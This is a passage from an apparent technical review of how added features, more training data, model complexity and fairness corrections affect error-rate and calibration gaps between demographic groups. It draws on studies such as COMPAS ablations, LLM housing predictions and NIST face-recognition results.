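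Elzayn and Goldin ran a feature ablation to check that their equation works on real data. They used COMPAS and three other standard datasets. Adult is American census data used to predict who earns more than $50,000, and its groups are women and men. German Credit is used to predict credit risk, and Bank Marketing is used to predict which customers of a Portuguese bank opened a new account. The groups in both are age ranges.

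On each dataset they trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting. They left out the group variable, started with one feature and added the rest in the order the dataset lists them. They then recalibrated every model with isotonic regression and sorted its scores into 20 ranges, each with the same number of people, to measure the calibration gaps.

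In all four datasets, the net total fell as the mean squared error fell, staying close to the line that the equation predicts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equation follows from global calibration and the researchers had just calibrated the scores. Only sampling error and the sorting into ranges could have moved the results off the line.

The changes in the parts of the total are more informative. As the models gained features, the shares from calibration gaps and balance gaps shifted, and some parts changed sign.

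Elzayn and Goldin report these shifts only in charts, and some of them may be noise. German Credit has just 1,000 people, so each range of scores contains at most 50. Elzayn and Goldin also tried only one order of features per dataset. They counted each category of a variable as a separate feature, so a model could be given the feature for being a clerk well before the one for being a manager.

### A simulation with a known outcome rule

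Di Bello and Gong (2023), in *Informational richness and its impact on algorithmic fairness*, simulated a population so that they would know exactly which features matter. Each person has 20 numerical attributes. The outcome is true if the weighted sum of a person's attributes passes a threshold, and false otherwise. The rule is the same for both groups, but 8 of the 20 attributes are distributed differently between them, as income or education might be, so the base rates differ.

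They then fitted probit regressions, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, adding one attribute at a time from none to all 20. In the main series, they trained the models on 100,000 people and mixed the attributes that differ between groups with those that don't. As the models gained attributes, the gap in positive predictive value narrowed and the mean squared error fell, reaching zero with all 20.

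Error-rate gaps and balance gaps were zero with no attributes, when everyone had the same score, and zero again with all 20. In between, some new attributes widened the gaps and others narrowed them.

Even the direction of the gaps depended on which attributes came first. When Di Bello and Gong started with the 12 attributes unrelated to group, the group with the higher base rate had the lower false positive rate and the higher false negative rate. This is the opposite of the pattern in COMPAS.

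Features unrelated to group can still produce a gap. Suppose that whether people default on a loan depends on their income, which differs between groups, and on how impulsive they are, which doesn't. A bank measures only impulsiveness. People in the poorer group who repay despite their low incomes tend to be unusually cautious, so they get lower risk scores than people in the richer group who repay. Defaulters in the poorer group also get lower risk scores than defaulters in the richer group, because it took less impulsiveness to make them default.

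The equations from the main derivation give the size of the effect. If a globally calibrated score is unrelated to group, Cov(Z, G) is zero, and

$$\delta_C=D\times\mathrm{Var}(Y),\qquad \delta_B=-D\times\mathrm{Var}(Z)$$

where D is again group 1's share of the positives minus its share of the negatives. The calibration part stays where it was when everyone had the same score. The balance part starts at zero and moves further from it as the scores become more informative.

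In this case the net total falls only because the gaps cancel. Take two groups of equal size with base rates of 50% and 30%, and suppose that features unrelated to group explain 40% of the variation in outcomes. Then δ_C is still 0.050, but δ_B has gone from 0 to −0.020. The net total has fallen by 40% to 0.030, while the absolute total has risen by at least 40%, to 0.070 or more. (These figures, and those in the example about prior arrests below, are this report's own calculations.)

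The same reasoning limits what Di Bello and Gong found about predictive parity, which they measured by positive predictive value. If both groups have the same selection rate, then

$$\text{base-rate gap}=P(\hat Y=1)\,\Delta PPV+P(\hat Y=0)\,\Delta FOR$$

where FOR is the false omission rate. A score that is unrelated to group selects both groups at the same rate. So for a given share of people flagged, a smaller gap among them means a larger gap among everyone else. To close both gaps, the model needs the features that carry the difference between the groups, and adding just any informative features won't do it.

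Di Bello and Gong also relaxed some of the simulation's assumptions. With only 100 people to train on, no model reached perfect accuracy, even with all 20 attributes. Adding misspecified attributes did not affect accuracy. Finally, they made the outcome partly random, so that two people with identical attributes could behave differently. Accuracy and every fairness measure got worse, and gaps remained even with all 20 attributes.

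The random version is probably the closest to real life. Di Bello and Gong suggest judging a model by how close its gap is to the one that remains with full information, rather than to zero. This is sensible in principle, but a court can't calculate that remaining gap without the best possible model.

### Whether error-rate gaps should count

Di Bello and Gong conclude that equality of error rates deserves little weight as a criterion of fairness. Their argument starts from conscientiousness, their term for roughly how fully a decision-maker uses the relevant information. A doctor who considers all of a patient's symptoms is more conscientious than one who considers two. In the simulation, accuracy and predictive parity improved along with conscientiousness, but equality of error rates often didn't, so keeping error rates equal might require ignoring good evidence.

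One reply is that a gap can matter even if the best remedy temporarily makes it worse. Surgery often increases pain before reducing it, but that doesn't make pain unimportant. The simulation shows that the two goals can conflict, but not which should take priority.

Di Bello and Gong also argue that a person's risk of misclassification should be judged by the most specific description available. If a Black person and a white person have the same income, education and health, an algorithm that uses only those features treats them identically, so neither is more likely than the other to be misclassified. An error-rate gap appears only in averages over whole groups, which leave out most of the information the algorithm uses about each person.

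This is true of any algorithm that ignores group membership, including a terrible one. A questionnaire that works only for group 0, like the one in the earlier example, would pass this test because two people with the same answers get the same score. Yet low-risk people in group 1 would have no way to show that they are low-risk. Comparing error rates is one of the simplest ways to notice this problem.

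Di Bello and Gong have a partial answer. They say that fairness may require equal conscientiousness towards different groups, and in their simulation one group needed fewer attributes than the other to reach the same accuracy. So it might be fair to collect different features for different groups until the predictions are equally good for both. But a court would then have to compare errors between groups after all, to know which group needs more features.

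Di Bello and Gong also consider the objection that error-rate gaps reflect older injustices. If Black applicants had less access to good schools and jobs, more of the creditworthy ones may look risky on paper, and a bank will wrongly reject them more often. They reply that the disadvantaged group can have the higher or the lower rate of false rejections, depending on the features, and that a lower rate might even help to undo the injustice. This is a good reason to check which group a gap harms, but it is little comfort to disadvantaged applicants when the gap does harm them.

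Their examples of manipulation apply to both kinds of parity. A bank could improve either metric without assessing anyone more carefully. It could equalise its false positive rates by attracting more applicants from one group who are obviously creditworthy. Or it could give everyone in a group the group's base rate as a score, which is calibrated but ignores everything else about them. The argument seems stronger against forcing error rates to be equal than against measuring them.

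### Larger feature sets in real data

The best-known result in favour of more features comes from *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness* (Zhang and Harman, 2021), which found that adding features improved accuracy and increased fairness by 38% on average. More training data did not improve fairness, and could reduce it further when the models had too few features.

This fits the earlier distinction between better features and better use of the same features. When a model has few features, more data only moves it towards the best score those features allow, and that score may have larger gaps in error rates between groups than the model had before.

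However, the 38% is hard to interpret on its own. A gap that shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01 and one that shrinks from 0.40 to 0.20 both count as a 50% reduction. Fairness could also have worsened in many cases even though it improved on average.

Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) used a similar design in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*. They trained four kinds of model on five datasets, starting with three features plus the group variable and adding one feature at a time. They repeated this 50 times, shuffling the order of the features each time, which is an improvement on using a single order.

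They wanted to know whether bias in the training labels predicts bias in the model, so they report correlations between the two rather than how much the gaps changed. They found no clear correlation when they varied the number of features, which was almost inevitable because the base rates in the labels don't depend on the features. They say larger feature sets usually make models fairer, but they give no figure to compare with the 38%. Their measures also compare only selection rates, so they would miss a change in error rates.

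A more recent experiment casts doubt on any general rule. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, used the Adult data to test the advice to include all features. They first ran an algorithm to infer which variables influence which, but it could not determine the direction of two links, including the one between gender and occupation. They then generated synthetic data from two of the possible causal graphs, trained logistic regressions on each dataset, and dropped various sets of features.

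In the version where gender influences occupation, dropping features usually widened the gap in true positive rate. Leaving out working hours and marital status widened it by 0.15, but leaving out education, relationship and age narrowed it by up to 0.13. In the version where occupation influences gender, dropping features narrowed the gap every time, also by up to 0.13. An analyst with only the original data could not have told which version was right, or predicted whether adding features would narrow the gap.

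This example doesn't show that the advice usually fails, because Monjezi and colleagues designed their method to search for datasets on which a recommended practice fails, and the data are synthetic. They also report that earlier work agrees at least partly with Zhang and Harman. Biswas and Rajan found that selecting a subset of the features often makes a model less fair, though the effect depends on the selection method.

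### Language models and housing placement

Features can also be text. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, used language models to predict where homeless people would end up living. Their data cover 471 clients of a nonprofit that does street outreach. The outcome has four levels, from staying on the streets to permanent supportive housing.

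Lee and colleagues gave each client's record to one of two Llama models, with 17 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used some models without training them on this task and fine-tuned others, training them further on some of the clients. In some runs they added a summary of the outreach workers' case notes, and in others the strongest single predictor, which was the best placement the client had reached before 2019.

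Each gap in the table is the difference between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate, by race and gender. The mean gap is the average of these gaps over the four levels.

| Model | Added to the prompt | Percent correct | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17B, no training | Nothing | 33.1% | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| 17B, no training | Strongest feature | 61.5% | 0.042 | 0.141 |
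| 17B, no training | Summary | 47.0% | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| 17B, no training | Both | 59.7% | 0.032 | 0.155 |
| 70B, no training | Nothing | 23.2% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | Nothing | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | Strongest feature | 69.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | Summary | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | Both | 68.6% | 0.060 | 0.470 |
| Random forest | (not a language model) | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |

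Adding the strongest feature to the smaller model nearly doubled the percent correct and raised the mean gap by half. Lee and colleagues suggest that past placements reflect unequal access to housing, so a model that relies on them repeats the inequality. Adding the same feature to the fine-tuned model narrowed the mean gap but did not improve accuracy. Case-note summaries narrowed the fine-tuned model's mean gap from 0.071 to 0.021 with almost no loss of accuracy. However, adding both the summary and the strongest feature produced the largest single gap in the table.

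These reversals are weak evidence because the test set is tiny, with 15% of the clients, or about 71 people. The data have roughly four men for every woman, so perhaps 14 of the 71 are women, or three or four at each level if they are spread evenly. One changed prediction would then move the women's true positive rate at that level by 25 to 33 points. The rise in accuracy from 33% to 62% is too large to be chance, but the fall from 70.2% to 68.6% amounts to about one more client misclassified.

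The strongest feature, earlier placements, may not have been new information to the model either. Lee and colleagues list it among the facts in each client's record, and they describe adding it to the prompt as a cue about what matters. If so, the experiment measured the effect of a model paying more attention to a feature it already had. When they added up to ten further features to the smaller model with summaries, the mean gap was between 0.036 and 0.051, compared with 0.032 for the strongest feature alone.

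The large model without training has the smallest mean gap in the table, but it is right less often than random guessing among four levels. A model can have nearly equal error rates because it is bad for everyone. Studies that start from a very weak model and measure error-rate gaps are therefore likely to find that the first useful features make the model less fair, even if the net total falls.

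### Group membership and its proxies

A feature's effect on the gaps also depends on whether it mainly identifies a person's group or helps tell individuals apart. *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* (2021) compares both kinds of feature in the Adult data.

Capital gains and losses made the model more accurate and less biased. Relationship and marital status, which are correlated with sex, made it less fair. In a second dataset, on health, a feature based on the number of drugs a patient takes improved accuracy but reduced fairness, while the number of insurance claims reduced both.

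*Navigating Ensemble Configurations for Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) concludes from similar results that people who want to reduce bias should consider collecting more features instead of more examples, and should make sure the new features are not correlated with group membership. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) also supports collecting more features, arguing that when unfairness comes from unmeasured predictive variables, the remedy is to collect them rather than constrain the model.

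The second half is too simple. As the loan example shows, features unrelated to group leave the calibration gaps in place and can create error-rate gaps in the opposite direction. Income differs between groups, but it is also a strong predictor of which individuals will repay, and a bank that refused to use it would misjudge people in both groups. It is better to ask how much a new feature improves predictions within each group.

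Removing the group variable often changes little, because other features can stand in for it. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) covers four models that predict whether patients will stay on medication for opioid addiction. Without the sensitive attributes, the models performed about as well as before, and the gaps between groups persisted.

*Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare* (2021) reports more encouraging results. In models of how long patients stay in hospital, leaving out age, gender or race often reduced the variation in performance between groups by 10% to 30%, while performance itself mostly changed by less than 5%. But this variation is a different measure from an error-rate gap, and the difference was not statistically significant in the gender example.

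A more drastic approach removes everything in the features that reveals group membership. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tests such a method on several feature sets. With the method at full strength, the selection-rate gap was 0.10 or less in every case, but the error-rate gap was at least as large as an ordinary model's. On a Dutch dataset, the error-rate gap rose to 0.31. These results match the equations for a score unrelated to group, in which selection rates become equal and the balance gaps grow with the information that remains.

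The choice of threshold can hide the problem. With a default threshold of 0.5, both gaps shrank on three of the datasets, including COMPAS, because the model made very few positive predictions, much like the earlier classifier that flagged nobody.

### The order of the features

The effect of a feature also depends on which other features the model uses. Suppose again that two equally large groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. A court can use two features, neighbourhood and prior arrests. Neighbourhood is a full proxy for group. Prior arrests are more informative. In both groups, 80% of reoffenders have a prior arrest, compared with 30% of non-reoffenders in group 1 and 20% in group 0. In each row of the table, the model makes the best possible use of the features it has.

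| Features | MSE | Net total | Balance gap, negative class | Balance gap, positive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.230 | 0.048 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prior arrests | 0.168 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Both | 0.165 | 0.034 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

If the court adds prior arrests first, the gap among non-reoffenders widens from 0 to 0.05. If it adds them after neighbourhood, the gap narrows from 0.20 to 0.17. Two researchers who added the features in different orders would therefore disagree about whether prior arrests make the model fairer, although both would end up with the same model. The net total falls at every step in either order.

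Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that adding the same feature can make one set of features fairer and another less fair, as measured by equalized odds, among other criteria. The effect also depends on whether the person using the features wants to discriminate, predict accurately or be fair, even if the added feature is unrelated to group. So nobody can certify a feature as fair without knowing which other features the model uses and what its user is trying to do.

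This may be why marital status looks harmful in one analysis of the Adult data, while in one of Monjezi and colleagues' versions, dropping it along with working hours widened the gap. It also limits the audit proposed in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), which removes features one at a time. The audit usefully checks whether the remaining disparity could be due to chance, but it measures each feature's effect only when every other feature is already present. In the example, it would miss that prior arrests widen the gap when they are added first.

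One solution is to average a feature's effect over every possible order. This is the idea behind the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In the example, neighbourhood would account for 0.16 of the final 0.17 gap among non-reoffenders, and prior arrests for 0.01. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) applies this and related methods to a difference in true positive rate between men and women. By one of the related methods, age added 0.82 to the men's advantage and marital status subtracted 0.40.

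These averages help explain where a gap in an existing model comes from, but they are less useful to a court deciding whether to add a questionnaire, because the court needs to know how the questionnaire would change its current model.

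## Experiments that vary training data, model size and model generation

A court that can't get new features can still make better use of its existing ones by training its classifier on data from more people or by using a more flexible model. Either change may help one group more than another.

### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues split a model's error into noise, bias and variance to explain why it predicts one group worse than another. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available features. The other two terms describe what would happen if someone trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of people. Bias is the error from the difference between the models' average prediction and the best one, and variance is the error from predictions changing between samples.

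Suppose 30% of defendants with a certain set of features reoffend. The best score for them is 0.30, and its expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the noise. Now suppose half of the training samples produce a score of 0.40 and half produce 0.60. The average score is 0.50, so the bias is 0.20² = 0.04. Each score is 0.10 away from the average, so the variance is 0.10² = 0.01. The expected squared error is the sum of the three, 0.26.

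Averaging each part over the members of a group gives the group's total error, and the gap between two groups is the sum of three differences:

$$\text{gap}=\big|(\text{noise}_1-\text{noise}_0)+(\text{bias}_1-\text{bias}_0)+(\text{variance}_1-\text{variance}_0)\big|$$

Each part has its own remedy.

| Part | Why it may be larger in one group | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The features reveal less about its members | Measure more informative features |
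| Bias | The form of the model fits that group badly | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | It has few training examples, or its members vary more | Collect more examples, especially from that group |

The differences can be positive or negative, so they can offset one another. If one group has more noise and the other has more variance, their errors might be equal, and extra training data would then make them unequal by removing the variance. Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors unless it is given additional information or makes worse predictions than the features allow.

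With yes/no predictions, variance can reduce errors. If most training samples lead to the wrong prediction about a person, an unstable model is still occasionally right about them, and more data would make it wrong more often.

In practice it is hard to tell whether bias, variance or noise causes a gap between groups. An analyst can estimate the variance by retraining the model on random subsets of the data, but has no reliable way to separate noise from bias when there are many features. Training a different kind of model on the same features partly solves this. The noise stays the same, so any change in the gap that variance doesn't explain must come from bias.

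### How a gap changes with more data

Chen and colleagues assume that once the training set is fairly large, each group's error follows a learning curve of the form

$$\text{error}_g=\alpha_g\,n_g^{-\beta_g}+\delta_g$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g. The error that more data can remove is proportional to α_g, and β_g determines how quickly it shrinks as n_g grows. The last term, δ_g, is the error that would remain with unlimited data because of noise and any bias in the model. Curves of this shape fit many kinds of model, including neural networks.

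The gap between two such curves doesn't have to shrink steadily. In the table, group 0 has α = 3 and β = 0.5, while group 1 has α = 1 and β = 0.25, so group 1's error falls more slowly. Both have δ = 0.10.

| Examples per group | Error, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.016 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.195 | 0.278 | 0.083 | 1.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.130 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 1.54 |
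| 100,000 | 0.109 | 0.156 | 0.047 | 1.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.103 | 0.132 | 0.029 | 1.28 |

Both groups' errors fall with each increase in training data, but the gap between them grows until there are about 1,300 examples per group, then shrinks. A researcher who increased the training set from 100 examples to 10,000 would conclude that more data makes the model less fair, while one who went from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would conclude the opposite.

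If the groups have different values of δ, the gap settles at the difference between them instead of disappearing. Chen and colleagues also show that two such curves can cross twice, and give the example of 100/n² + 1 and 50/n. If n is in thousands, the gap between these curves closes at about 2,000 examples, opens in the other direction, closes again at about 48,000 and then reopens permanently. Results from two or three training set sizes are therefore an unreliable guide to how a gap will change with more data.

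### Income, mortality and book reviews

Chen and colleagues fitted these curves to three real prediction tasks. On the Adult census data, they trained a random forest to predict who earns more than $50,000, without using gender as a feature. It missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. It also wrongly marked 3% of lower-earning women and 11% of lower-earning men as high earners.

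Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the gap in false negative rate by 40%. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would reduce this gap from 0.06 with the full dataset to about 0.04, which would help high-earning women somewhat. They also suggest that it would leave the gap in false positive rate at about 0.08.

The model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.13 for men and 0.06 for women. Most of the difference comes from the base rates, which are about 30% for men and 10% for women. Predicting each group's base rate for everyone in it would already give Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.09. Relative to those, the model left roughly 60% to 70% of the variation unexplained in both groups. Base rates also affect Chen and colleagues' finding that men's incomes are noisier, because an outcome that few people have is easy to predict correctly most of the time.

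Chen and colleagues also looked for cases where the features might be less informative about women. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations the rates were much closer, at 54% for women and 46% for men. They suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, which is a way to reduce noise.

The second task was to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from the notes that staff wrote in the first 48 hours. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only about 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Mortality was also lowest among Hispanic patients, which probably helped reduce their error, but Black patients had a similar mortality rate and a very different error.

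More training data narrowed some of the differences between ethnic groups. But among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30%, and Chen and colleagues estimated that more data would not help. They recommended adding features such as laboratory results.

In the third task, predicting ratings from 13,244 book reviews, the mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, who wrote only 18% of the books reviewed. More data lowered both errors, but a gap remained at the sizes Chen and colleagues tested. Their fitted curves imply that with unlimited data both errors would fall to about 0.001 and the gap would nearly disappear. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that the text of a review determines its rating almost exactly. They acknowledge that δ, the error that would remain with unlimited data, is difficult to estimate.

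In a more direct test on the same data, Chen and colleagues trained a linear regression on 1,939 reviews of men's books and varied the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth as many to the same number. As the number rose, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. Adding examples from one group therefore changed the gap substantially, but training on equal numbers of reviews did not make the errors equal.

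### The mix of groups in the training data

In a well-known medical case, the mix of people in the training data caused the gap. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948, recruited almost only white people until 1994. Doctors used its results to predict heart disease, but the predictions were inaccurate for other groups. The risk factors were adequate, and when researchers re-estimated their weights on more diverse patients, the predictions worked about equally well across racial groups.

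Borza and colleagues also ask how many examples each group needs. They consider a model with a single feature and a threshold for each group, which the model has to estimate from noisy labels. The expected difference in error is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\left(\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{n_0}}-\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right)$$

where σ measures how noisy a group's labels are. The errors are equal when n₀/n₁ = σ₀²/σ₁². If one group's labels are three times as noisy, it needs nine times as many examples, which may be more than anyone can collect. The formula covers only the error from misestimating the thresholds, which corresponds to variance. It leaves out the error that remains with unlimited data, so it is too optimistic about closing a gap this way.

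Their experiments support this. In the Adult data, they varied one group's share of the training set from 0% to 100% in 5-point steps. This made little difference to how well the model predicted either group, except when the share was near 0% or 100%. Ceccon and colleagues got a similar result when they left a group out of training.

Borza and colleagues also used records of 48,612 intensive-care patients from many hospitals. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random person in the positive class scores higher than a random person in the negative class. With random sampling, they could choose a mix that equalised AUC between age groups, but no mix did this for ethnicity or gender.

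The results were worse when the desired mix was reached by choosing hospitals, as a real study might do. Once a group's share of the training data exceeded its share of the test data, adding more of its members lowered AUC for every group, both for ethnicity and for gender. This is probably because hospitals differ in much more than their patients' ethnicity and gender, so choosing them for their demographics changes other things too.

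### More flexible models

When changing the mix did not help, Borza and colleagues tried making the model more complex. They used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They varied the number of trees from 1 to 500 and the depth of each from 1 to 8, on the Adult data and on datasets about law students and crime in American communities.

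As the models became more complex, the differences between groups in AUC, true positive rate and true negative rate mostly shrank, but two cases, one in the law school data and one in the crime data, showed no significant improvement. Overall AUC also tended to rise, though it fell somewhat in the most complex models, those with at least 200 trees and a depth of at least 5. Most of the reduction in group differences had occurred before that point.

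One would expect this if the simple models had more bias for one group. A tree of depth 1 sorts people by a single question, such as whether they are married. If marital status predicts men's incomes better than women's, the tree will be more accurate for men until it is deep enough to use more questions.

The result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' theorem, which sets a minimum for how strongly a learned score violates equalized odds. This minimum rises as the score's excess risk falls, but a simple model's violation can be far above it, so a better model can still have a smaller violation.

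Borza and colleagues report these results as colour charts without exact figures, and they tested one type of model on three datasets that are tiny by modern standards. They also appear to have weighted the training examples so that the positive and negative classes counted equally, which inflates scores when the outcome is rare. Elzayn and Goldin's equation would then not apply without recalibration. Still, the results are fairly good evidence that a gap in a very simple model may be due to its simplicity, and a more complex model is easy to try.

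### Differences and ratios

Chen et al. and Borza et al. compare groups by subtracting one group's rate from another's. Dividing one rate by the other can lead to the opposite conclusion.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, group 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Error rate, group 1 | 20% | 6% |
| Difference | 10 points | 5 points |
| Ratio of error rates | 2 | 6 |
| Ratio of accuracy rates | 1.13 | 1.05 |
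| Error rate of the worst-off group | 20% | 6% |

The difference between the groups' error rates has halved, but the ratio between them has tripled. The ratio of the groups' accuracy rates, calculated from the same predictions, has moved towards 1. The worst-off group's error rate has fallen by 70%.

The new model is clearly better for members of group 1, who now have 5 more errors per 100 people than the other group, down from 10. But if the groups are the same size, group 1's share of all errors has risen from 67% to 86%. The difference between the groups' error rates is probably the better guide to how much harm a gap does. The ratio is better for checking whether one group got less of the progress, but it becomes unreliable when errors are rare, because a few chance errors in the better-off group can change it a lot.

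The difference and the ratio can move in opposite directions even when a single model is trained on more data. In the learning-curve example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples per group lowers the difference from 0.083 to 0.070 but raises the ratio from 1.43 to 1.54. Elzayn and Goldin's net total is a weighted sum of differences, so it can fall towards zero while the ratios grow.

### Object recognition across world regions

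In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether the gaps narrow when a whole field produces better models. They compared 98 image-recognition models, from older designs to CLIP, a family of large models trained on images and their captions. The test images were photos that people around the world had taken of household objects in their own homes.

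On DollarStreet, a dataset covering 54 countries, the best models were 19 points more accurate overall than the weakest. But accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa, and the absolute gap between the two regions more than tripled. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points.

Better models lowered the error rate in both Europe and Africa, the region with the highest rate, but the difference between the two grew. The ratio of their error rates must have grown as well, because the difference increased while Europe's rate fell. Whether this counts as progress in fairness depends on which of the three measures one uses.

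Most of the widening seems to have happened among the weakest models. ResNets, an older family, already had an average gap of 14.5 points, and the best CLIP model's gap was only 2.5 points larger. This pattern resembles the early part of a learning curve in which the gap widens and then narrows, but there was no sign yet of narrowing.

GeoDE, a second dataset of household photographs, showed much less of a problem. The average gap was 5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model. Accuracy rose at similar rates in different regions, and a model's score on standard benchmarks did not predict its gap. The difference between the two datasets is a reason not to rely on the tripling alone.

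Richards and colleagues also used more representative images to retrain only a model's last layer, which turns the information extracted from an image into a final answer. In these early experiments, the gap shrank by more than two-thirds on both datasets. The models had apparently already extracted most of the information they needed from the African photographs, so the gap was not mainly due to noise.

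### Face recognition

In face recognition, a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, reported that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Gaps in false negatives were much smaller. NIST expected the more accurate algorithms to have smaller gaps, since they made many fewer errors. This is reasonable for absolute differences, which can't exceed the worst-off group's error rate, but fewer errors don't imply smaller ratios between groups.

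The way the industry measures accuracy is another reason to doubt that more accurate face recognition algorithms will have smaller gaps in false positives between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* (March 2025) has a table of false positives in one-to-one comparisons, which gives the rates of the best-off and worst-off groups and several ratios between groups. For this table, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.003% of comparisons between different people produce a false positive overall, then uses false negatives to show which algorithms are more accurate. A better algorithm makes fewer false negatives at the same overall false positive rate, so years of progress need not shrink the false positive gaps at all.

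NIST also tests searches, in which an algorithm compares one photograph with a database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, compares eight groups defined by sex and region of birth. With one algorithm, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than 3 times that of East European women.

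These ratios partly depend on who is in the database, because an algorithm has more chances to make a false match when more people in it resemble the person in the photograph. NIST's database had 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. That difference could explain a factor of about 3, but hardly one of 200. The database had only 10,675 West African women, so the factor of 19 probably understates how badly the algorithm distinguishes them from one another.

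One-to-one comparisons avoid this complication. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a presentation of NIST's results, describes "broad durable gains" in accuracy, including a fall in one developer's false negatives between 2017 and 2026. But large gaps in false positives between groups persist in fairly recent software. For an algorithm from March 2023, the false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The second rate is about 220 times the first, though the difference is only 1.4 percentage points.

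Even much smaller differences matter when an algorithm makes many comparisons. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, the casino gets about 5 false alarms a day. At 1 in 10,000, it gets nearly 500, although the two rates differ by only 0.01 percentage points. This is a good reason for NIST to report ratios, because a regulator who looked only at absolute differences per comparison would miss the problem.

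These figures show that high accuracy and very large false positive ratios can coexist, but not whether the ratios have been growing or shrinking, because none of them tracks the gap across successive versions of the same algorithm. Elzayn and Goldin's equation doesn't answer that question either, because it requires global calibration. Similarity scores lack this because, as NIST warns, they are not probabilities of a match.

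The gaps in the two kinds of error seem to have different causes and so may need different remedies. According to FRTE Demographics, false negatives depend strongly on image quality, which drops when, for example, a camera underexposes dark skin or sits at the wrong height for very tall or short people. Such photographs contain less information about those people, which is noise in Chen and colleagues' sense, and the remedy is better photography. False positive gaps appear even with excellent photographs, and NIST mentions a shortage of training images from some groups as a possible cause. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation.

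Developers can also choose a flattering comparison. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* (2022), Corsight announced equal false match rates for Black and white men and women. In NIST's results that July, Corsight's highest false negative rate for any group was only 1% above the geometric mean across groups, but its highest false match rate was more than 20 times the geometric mean.

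Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (2026) reports that average errors and demographic disparities are both falling among the newest algorithms NIST has tested for estimating a person's age from a photograph.

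## What fairness corrections do at a given level of accuracy

A designer can also change a classifier's gaps directly, without new features or data. The equation that Elzayn and Goldin proved implies that a correction that keeps a score globally calibrated and leaves its MSE unchanged can only move net unfairness from one kind of gap to another. A correction that raises the MSE increases net unfairness.

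### Exchanging one gap for another

Take the earlier yes/no classifier for two groups of 1,000, whose true and false positive rates are 80% and 30% in group 1 and 70% and 20% in group 0. A court that wants equal error rates can use a randomised rule of the kind Hardt and colleagues proposed. It clears one in eleven of the flagged people in group 1, chosen by lot, and flags one in eleven of the unflagged people in group 0. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 72.7% and a false positive rate of 27.3%. (The figures for this and the other hypothetical examples below are the author's own calculations.)

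| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rate | 10.0 points | 0 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 10.0 points | 0 |
| Gap in positive predictive value (PPV) | 12.7 points | 19.4 points |
| Gap in false omission rate (FOR) | 8.4 points | 13.4 points |
| Percent correct | 76.0% | 72.7% |
| MSE of the derived score | 0.177 | 0.192 |
| Net total | 0.037 | 0.040 |

The error-rate gaps are gone, but both gaps in predictive value have grown by more than half. The lottery also clears 50 people in group 1, about 36 of whom will reoffend, and flags 59 people in group 0, about 51 of whom will not.

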